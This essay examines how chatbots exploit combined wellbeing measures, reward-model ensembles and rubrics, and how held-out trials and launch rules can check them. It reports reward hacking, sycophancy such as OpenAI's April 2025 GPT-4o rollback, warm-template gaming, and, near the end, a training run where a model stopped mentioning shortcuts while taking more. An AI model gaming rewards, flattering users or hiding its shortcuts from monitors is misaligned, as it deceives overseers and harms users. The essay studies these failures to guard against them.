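Averaging also makes shared error a larger fraction of the error that remains. With $r = 0.6$, each score's error has a shared part with a variance of 5.4 and a separate part with a variance of 3.6. Averaging four scores cuts the variance of the separate part to 0.9 but leaves the shared part at 5.4, so the shared part grows from 60% of the error variance to 86%. Training on the average then mostly exploits errors common to all the measures.

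Checking whether measures agree can be a misleading way to validate them, because agreement can come from shared errors. In this example, two scores with independent errors have a correlation of only 0.1, because they share only the true benefit. Two scores whose errors correlate at 0.6 have a correlation of 0.64, so a developer who chose the pair with the higher correlation would choose the worse pair.

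### A shared taste for pleasantness

A friendly reply that takes the user's side may well score higher on a survey, with a judge model and with a panel of human raters. The user leaves in a better mood, raters tend to like agreement, and developers often train judge models on what raters like. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated flattering replies higher, and readers in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study rated templated replies above those of human writers. Averaging the three measures would even out random errors, such as a user's bad day or a judge's misreading, but would keep their shared bias toward pleasantness. Nobody has measured how strongly these errors correlate for wellbeing, so the correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration.

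Using several judge models may not help much either. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a rubric item that all three stronger judges rejected. In 36% of them the reply met only part of the item, in 35% the judge credited something the reply hadn't said, and in 29% the reply was on the right topic but missed the specific point. The weak training judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong training judge, but in almost the same proportions. The two judges may have erred on different replies, but a chatbot that learns to get credit from one judge by partly satisfying rubric items will probably get credit from another the same way.

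### Sums, minimums and limits

The simplest way to combine measures is a weighted sum, which lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. In the earlier example of the user who quarrelled with her sister, the developer could score a flattering reply and a candid one on four measures, including how the sister thinks things went afterwards.

| Reply | Survey | Judge | Rater | Sister | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
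|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6.5 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Candid | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.25 | 6 | 6.2 |

The mean favours flattery because three measures share the same weakness and outvote the fourth. The other two rules, which Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested on reward models, favour candour. One takes the lowest score. The other starts from the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

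$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i S_i \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(S_i - \bar{S}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the mean score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty (0.5 in the table). The minimum has a simple guarantee: if at least one measure doesn't overrate a reply, the minimum doesn't either. Without the sister's score, though, all three rules would give the flattering reply an 8 and the candid one a 6.

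Using the minimum has drawbacks. If the four errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 9, the minimum has an error variance of about 4.4, nearly twice that of the average. The minimum also requires scores on a common scale, and a measure that is easy to pass has little effect on it. For example, OpenAI's emotional-reliance scores for its recent models are mostly above 0.95. If satisfaction, also scored from 0 to 1, is around 0.8, the minimum of the two is nearly always the satisfaction score.

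A developer can instead set a target for each measure and stop rewarding anything beyond it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, did this with GPT-2, a small early language model, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched what a person had actually said next, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. An average of other text-quality metrics stood in for the truth. As they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point, and their most successful method holds every reward at its own:

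$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[S_i] = \theta_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the target for measure $i$. The algorithm raises a measure's weight while its score is below the target and lowers it when the score is above, so nobody has to choose the weights in advance. The algorithm beat a weighted sum whose weights the researchers had tuned over ten runs, and it held up better when they trained three times as long.

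The targets have to be accurate, since setting them 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Finding each target separately also gave worse results, because the two rewards were correlated and the best joint targets differed from the separate ones. Moskovitz and colleagues concede that finding the targets takes some access to the true measure. They could query theirs whenever they liked, but a developer training on wellbeing measures can't. A target also limits how far a score rises without controlling how it gets there. A chatbot can meet a target of 7 out of 10 for average satisfaction by helping people or by flattering them.

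### Ensembles of reward models

Most of the early evidence on combining scores comes from ensembles, groups of reward models that score the same replies. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data, changing only the random seed, and used a larger reward model as the standard for true quality. They also mislabelled a quarter of the data to mimic disagreement between human raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies, selecting by the mean score eventually led to worse replies when the data was mislabelled, but selecting by the minimum score or with a penalty for disagreement did not. All three rules outperformed single reward models, by up to about 75%. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules still needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

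That result is encouraging for errors that come from random seeds and bad labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked at errors that come from pretraining. They pretrained five language models separately and trained five reward models from each, using real human preferences. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best.

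Combining reward models from different pretraining runs improved results on a summarization task. A larger reward model scored the summaries picked by a single reward model above the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five runs. Using the minimum of the ensemble's scores was generally worse than using the mean or median, though the differences were small.

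Some habits still scored well with every reward model in the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims is seldom wrong. The researchers suggest that training moves the replies far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Penalizing disagreement between the models can't help there because they agree.

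Later work tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. According to a review in *UMM-RM* (2025), one approach gives a single shared model several scoring layers, but a comparison found this less effective than giving each ensemble member its own small set of adjusted weights. This fits the formula, since models that share more components probably share more errors. Five wellbeing judges built on the same language model would probably share errors for the same reason.

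A combined score can also look safer because the chatbot learns more slowly from it. To guard against this mistake, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the difference between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family, and whether the reward on the full rubric is still rising. If both the difference and the reward are small, the developer may only have trained the model less.

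### What no measure covers

Combining measures with independent errors doesn't help with something that none of them covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove two results about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model has limited resources and several attributes that people always want more of, such as comfort or candour. Each attribute has a minimum level, and the proxy rises with some attributes but leaves out at least one.

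Neth examines the result that if optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof is short. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured one. This would raise the proxy, so optimization could not yet have converged.

That may not be a disaster, since the gains could outweigh the loss. The second theorem gives the condition under which they don't. The condition is that, for every level $u$, the set of feasible states at least as good as $u$ is bounded and includes its boundary. Roughly, this means that any change pushed far enough becomes either impossible or bad. Then, for every incomplete proxy and every level $u$, however low, there is a floor for an omitted attribute low enough that fully optimizing the proxy ends at $u$ or worse. If the condition doesn't hold, this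 result fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

Adding a third good to the earlier example shows how much another measure helps. Let comfort $x$, candour $y$ and the user's ties to other people $z$ each start at 3, for a total of 9, under the limit $2^x + 2^y + 2^z \le 24$.

| Measured attributes | Total if the floor is 0 | Total if ties can fall to −5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 9 | 9 |
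| Comfort | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Comfort and candour | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| All three | 9 | 9 |

Measuring candour as well as comfort clearly helps, but the user still ends up worse off than before training. Comfort and candour can together gain at most 1.2 points, however much the chatbot sacrifices, while the loss of ties is limited only by the floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example of a content recommender whose designers value revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing. The total eventually falls whichever two of the four they optimize.

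The theorems depend on assumptions that may not hold for chatbots. Attributes of a good life don't always compete. For example, a chatbot that talks someone through an apology may improve both their honesty and their relationships. The theorems also assume unlimited optimization of a fixed proxy, but developers can limit the optimization or change the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the developer either hold the omitted attributes constant, which requires knowing what they are, or keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. They prove that revision works if the steps are small enough, the system wastes nothing, and the human can see every attribute between steps. With wellbeing, observing the attributes could take months at each step.

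### Hacking a rubric

A rubric is already a combination of measures, usually a weighted sum of a dozen or so small ones. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment looks like an example of the theorem. Strong judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when they had no rubric, but the same judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% when they had one.

One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% was for accuracy or leaving something out. During training, the share of "include" items that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and omission items they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, but the explanation is plausible because it is much easier to list what a good answer contains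 than every way an answer can go wrong. A rubric for caring replies would have the same imbalance if it rewarded sympathy, coping tips and referrals but had no item penalizing statements that don't apply to the person.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in the judging to see how a chatbot finds them. One judge scored each reply against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the reply had a chosen quirk. The quirks were particular words, a fixed format, blessing phrases and self-praise. The training reward was the sum of the rubric score, a sensible measure, and the bonus, a worthless one. In six of eight runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the total kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell.

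The model learned to exploit some quirks much sooner than others. On medical questions, it was exploiting blessing phrases by step 68 but self-praise only by step 460. Early in training, replies with blessing phrases had been about as likely to be good as replies without them, whereas replies with self-praise had tended to be worse. A quirk that accompanies good replies is rewarded along with them and spreads. If this holds more widely, a wellbeing judge's bias toward warmth would be among the first that a chatbot learns to exploit, because good support is usually warm.

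The damage also differed by quirk. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted quirk raised the score to 47.4. Training with the blessing-phrase quirk raised it only to 43.2, losing nearly all the benefit, and training with the self-praise quirk lowered it to 36.1. These are single runs on one small model, and real judges have many weaknesses at once, but the results show that including a good measure in the sum doesn't protect a chatbot from a bad one.

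Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) found unintended weaknesses in a combined reward in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. The reward was the sum of two scores from a judge model, one for matching the meaning of the real reply and one for including all its information. They had dropped two other criteria because the judge models' scores agreed poorly with people's. The version that reasoned before replying scored about 1.8 out of 2. In a blind comparison on 100 conversations, human annotators never preferred its replies to the real ones, although they had preferred the untrained model's replies 36.5% of the time. The trained model had become long-winded and overaccommodating, and it used many needless affirmations. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other exploits appeared.

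All of these exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge not used in training, but the researchers don't say how much less. On ordinary replies, its scores had correlated with the training judge's at above 0.5, so the researchers had thought the cheaper judge was good enough. Two judges can therefore agree reasonably well before training but disagree afterwards, which is when a second judge is most useful. Adding Claude to the reward would probably have removed these particular exploits, but training would then have favoured exploits that worked on both judges. This is a reason to keep some measures out of training altogether.

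### High satisfaction and low reliance

If the errors in two measures tend to point in opposite directions, their correlation $r$ is negative, and averaging the measures partly cancels the errors. With $r = -0.5$ and an error variance of $s^2 = 9$ for each measure, averaging the two reduces the error variance to 2.25, the same as averaging four measures with independent errors.

Satisfaction and low emotional reliance might be harder to game together than separately. Flattery raises users' satisfaction but probably also makes them more attached to the chatbot, which lowers the score for low reliance. Coldness has the opposite effects. Anderson and colleagues want support, truthfulness and the user's agency to be separate training targets, but they don't test a combination. No published experiment seems to have trained a chatbot on both satisfaction and low reliance.

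Suppose a developer scores four versions of a chatbot from 0 to 1 on each measure.

| Version | Satisfaction | Low reliance | Equal weights | 70% on satisfaction | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Curt | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Warm template with a referral | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

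With equal weights, the helpful version scores higher than both the flattering and the curt versions. It stays ahead as long as satisfaction has between about 39% and 61% of the weight. The flattering version wins above that range, and the curt version wins below it. Ranking the versions by their lowest score also keeps the flattering and curt versions from winning, as would requiring every score to be at least 0.6. Neither method needs weights.

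None of these rules stops the fourth version. For example, the chatbot tells the nurse who has been snapping at her children since her shifts changed, "That sounds exhausting, and it's obvious how much you love your kids. I'm glad you told me. A friend or a therapist could be a real support too." The warmth raises her satisfaction, and a judge model that checks for signs of dependence scores the reply well because it includes a referral. Neither the warmth nor the referral addresses her shifts. The measures' errors no longer cancel, because the chatbot has found a separate way to raise each score.

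Measuring reliance by behaviour would make the combined measures harder to game, since mentioning friends doesn't by itself reduce anyone's use of the chatbot. But if a user has been snapping at her children, the chatbot could be kind to her for two minutes and then wish her a good night. She would be satisfied and her use would be low, but she would still be snapping at her children.

Using both measures still helps because it removes the reward for two of the easiest shortcuts. They would probably work better as minimum requirements than as the goal. The developer could require a minimum score on both, give no credit for exceeding it, and reward progress on the problem the user brought. The template would then meet both minimums but get no further reward unless the nurse reported a few weeks later that evenings at home had become calmer. Her answer would also depend on her next rota and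 on how much she had come to like the chatbot.

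## Checking wellbeing without training on it

A developer can also leave wellbeing out of the reward and train the chatbot on something else, such as whether its answers are correct or whether its conduct fits a written description. The developer then measures users' wellbeing only to decide whether to release the finished model. Because this measure never affects an update, training can't teach the chatbot to exploit the measure's errors. Similarly, Mahmoud and colleagues exposed their medical model's exploits with three judge models that had played no part in its training.

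The held-out measure and the reward must have different weaknesses. If a developer trains a chatbot on users' approval and checks it with a satisfaction survey, flattery will raise both scores.

### A trial before release

The developer could randomly assign consenting users to the new version or the current one for a month, then have an outside firm ask about their lives a few weeks later, once the mood from their last chat has faded. Such a trial is practical. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 89% of the 2,028 people assigned to five versions of a chatbot completed a month-long trial.

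Comparing two versions of a chatbot shows which is better, but not whether either does any good. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which everybody used a chatbot, so holidays or the season may have caused the changes in loneliness. Adding a third group without the chatbot would solve this. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had some participants use the companion app Replika for 21 days while others played word games. However, its follow-up survey was open only to people who had completed the study, and a developer also needs to hear from those who quit. *Living with AI Companions* shows that this is possible even after a long gap. Of the 439 people who answered its survey again after about a year, 108 no longer used chatbots.

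The results of a wellbeing check can depend on when users are surveyed and what they are asked. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial ended. Gains in feeling competent and in control of one's life appeared only in that later survey. There was no detectable difference in mood or general wellbeing at any point, so a developer who asked only about those would have found no effect.

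In this trial, only 74% of the one-day group completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 86% of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the others less than $6. Correcting for the uneven drop-out gave similar results. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported much less AI use than the one-day group, but logs from the participants who shared them showed no significant difference in use. A release trial should therefore pay both groups equally and collect usage logs as well as survey answers.

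Subgroup results need the same care. The benefit of giving up AI was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but unrelated to how many minutes a day they used it. A developer who looked only at heavy users would have missed the link with length of use.

### Deciding in advance what blocks a launch

An obvious rule is to block a launch if the new version does significantly worse than the current one. But small trials rarely find significant differences, so a company could pass by recruiting fewer people. A better rule, which medical researchers use to test whether a new treatment is acceptably close to an old one, makes the company show that serious harm is unlikely:

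$$\hat{D} - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} > -\delta$$

Here $\hat{D}$ is the new version's measured wellbeing minus the current version's, SE is the standard error of that difference, and $\delta$ is the largest loss the company will accept.

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05 and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues. With 1,000 users per version, the standard error of the difference between versions is about 0.018, and a new version exactly as good as the current one passes 80% of the time. With 100 users, it passes only 14% of the time, so the company now has a reason to run a large trial.

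The company should apply the rule separately to each group it is worried about, and recruit extra people from the small ones. But each added test makes a harmless version more likely to fail at least one. With five groups of 1,000 users per version, an equally good version passes all five tests only 33% of the time. Doubling the size of each group raises this to 89% and requires 20,000 users in total. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025, so a large company could find enough people for most groups.

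The company also has to choose the questionnaires and the analysis in advance. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and MIT, used preregistered research questions and established scales for loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Zhao and colleagues list their departures from their registered plan, such as analysing all the survey waves instead of only the first and last, and report that the alternative analysis gave similar results. Disclosing such changes is good practice for researchers, but a company with a launch at stake shouldn't be able to choose its analysis after seeing the data.

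### Choosing among versions is optimization too

A developer who tests ten versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest wellbeing score has optimized for that score, even though no version was trained on it. This is the same as best-of-n sampling, except that the developer selects among whole chatbots instead of replies.

Even if all ten versions are equally good, their measured scores will differ by chance, and the highest of ten normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. With 250 users per version, each score has a standard error of 0.025, so the winner looks about 0.039 better than it is. The most helpful setting in the advice trial made a difference of only 0.05. With only two versions, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors.

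Testing the winner again on new users removes this inflation, but not an error that recurs in every trial. Suppose the true benefit of different versions has a standard deviation of 0.02, and their charm inflates users' answers by an amount that varies just as much. Even with unlimited users, picking the best of ten raises the score by 0.044 but wellbeing by only 0.022. After six releases, each chosen from ten variations on the last, the score has risen by 0.26 and wellbeing by 0.13, which is still a worthwhile gain. Reward training compares far more than ten alternatives, so a held-out measure should become unreliable much more slowly than one used in the reward.

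Reusing the survey also makes it less reliable. If a harmful version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer who makes small changes and tries five times has a 41% chance of getting one through. Staff also learn from each failure what scores well on the survey, and may build that into the next round of training.

A company can slow this down by publishing the number of attempts, demanding stronger evidence after each failure, and keeping one questionnaire in reserve for occasional audits. It could also tell the training team only whether a version passed, which protects the measure best but prevents the team from finding out who was harmed or how.

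### The April 2025 rollback

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed most of its checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

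Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally showed good results, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and began the rollout on 24 April. It began reversing the update four days later and has since called the launch the wrong decision.

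The A/B test was a weak check on this update because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A good result may have shown mainly that training had raised those ratings.

A launch rule fixed in advance wouldn't have helped if it had used the same metrics, because they were favourable. The testers' unease was valuable because it came from outside those metrics. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers were uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't conclude from this case that such unease should always stop a launch. A sensible compromise would be to have testers write down their concerns before they see any scores, and to delay the launch until someone has tested each concern directly.

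OpenAI made partly similar changes to its process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, said it would give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates. Volunteers may be unusually keen on the product, so they can't replace a random sample.

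*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of OpenAI's first statement, blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, but none of the changes OpenAI announced was a delayed measure of users' wellbeing. One obstacle to such a measure is the short time between updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks, and a month of use followed by a month's wait would take up most of that interval. The new process also didn't stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.2 Instant, which the company later admitted could sound preachy.

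### When training acts on the warning sign

A check can also fail because training acts on what it reveals. Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes mention that they are taking a shortcut to a high score. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on this written reasoning. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

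Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, so its behavior had not improved. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the model's admissions would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the fall. The affected run wasn't part of any released model and didn't involve users' wellbeing, but the same thing could happen to a chatbot that writes "She'll rate this higher if I agree with her" before flattering someone. If the developer penalises that sentence, the chatbot may stop writing it and keep flattering. The developer would do better to find the reward that encourages flattery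 and change it. Even then, repeatedly adjusting the training until the reasoning looks clean selects for clean-looking reasoning, though far more slowly than a penalty would.

### Training on conduct and reasons

A developer who uses wellbeing only as a check still needs something else to train on. One option is a description of good conduct and the reasons for it, such as the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. In it, Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to fixed rules because rules, such as always recommending professional help, can't anticipate every situation. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* adds that a model needs to understand why it should act in a certain way to apply a principle to new cases.

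The constitution's account of wellbeing avoids several of the simple targets that fail. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, rather than treating all reliance as bad. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, while someone trying to improve their own skills may need a different kind of help. The constitution also warns against both flattery and moralizing, so a chatbot that follows it shouldn't avoid one by doing the other.

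Conduct is also easier to train on than outcomes, because a grader can assess a reply immediately instead of waiting weeks and then guessing which of 300 replies helped. If the grader can recognise honesty, a chatbot rewarded for honest conduct earns no extra reward for influencing the user's survey answers.

That condition is the main weakness of the approach, because a grader of conduct is also a proxy. Claude's rankings of replies can help train later models, so if Claude mistakes a formulaic warm reply for real attention, it can pass that mistake on to them. Under the constitution, Claude should show that it cares about a lonely user having other sources of support, but a careless grader could reward any reply that mentions friends. The constitution also says that people should leave their conversations with Claude feeling better off, which a grader could judge only by the user's mood.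 Askell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on judgment makes a model's behaviour harder to evaluate, so these mistakes may be harder to spot than a broken rule.

Training on examples of good replies may reduce the problem, since the model imitates the examples instead of searching for the replies that score highest. The post *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* concludes that this stage of training is an effective place to shape the behaviour of Google's Gemini models. But people or models still have to choose the examples, and the post relied on an automatic rater to decide when Gemini had behaved badly.

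Explaining reasons to a model is also different from rewarding the reasons it gives. Williams and colleagues' chatbot justified harmful advice by citing the user's wellbeing, so a grader who rewarded caring explanations might have approved of the advice. Google's training run suggests that rewarding a model's reasons could also make its reasoning less useful as a check.

Even a perfect grader of conduct would miss some effects on people's lives. Most participants in Zhao and colleagues' study used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. During the two weeks without AI, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with coworkers instead. A chatbot that supplies a good recipe has done nothing wrong, and the transcript wouldn't show that the user would otherwise have phoned her mother. A randomized trial can detect that loss of contact, which is a strong reason to keep measuring outcomes when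 training on conduct.
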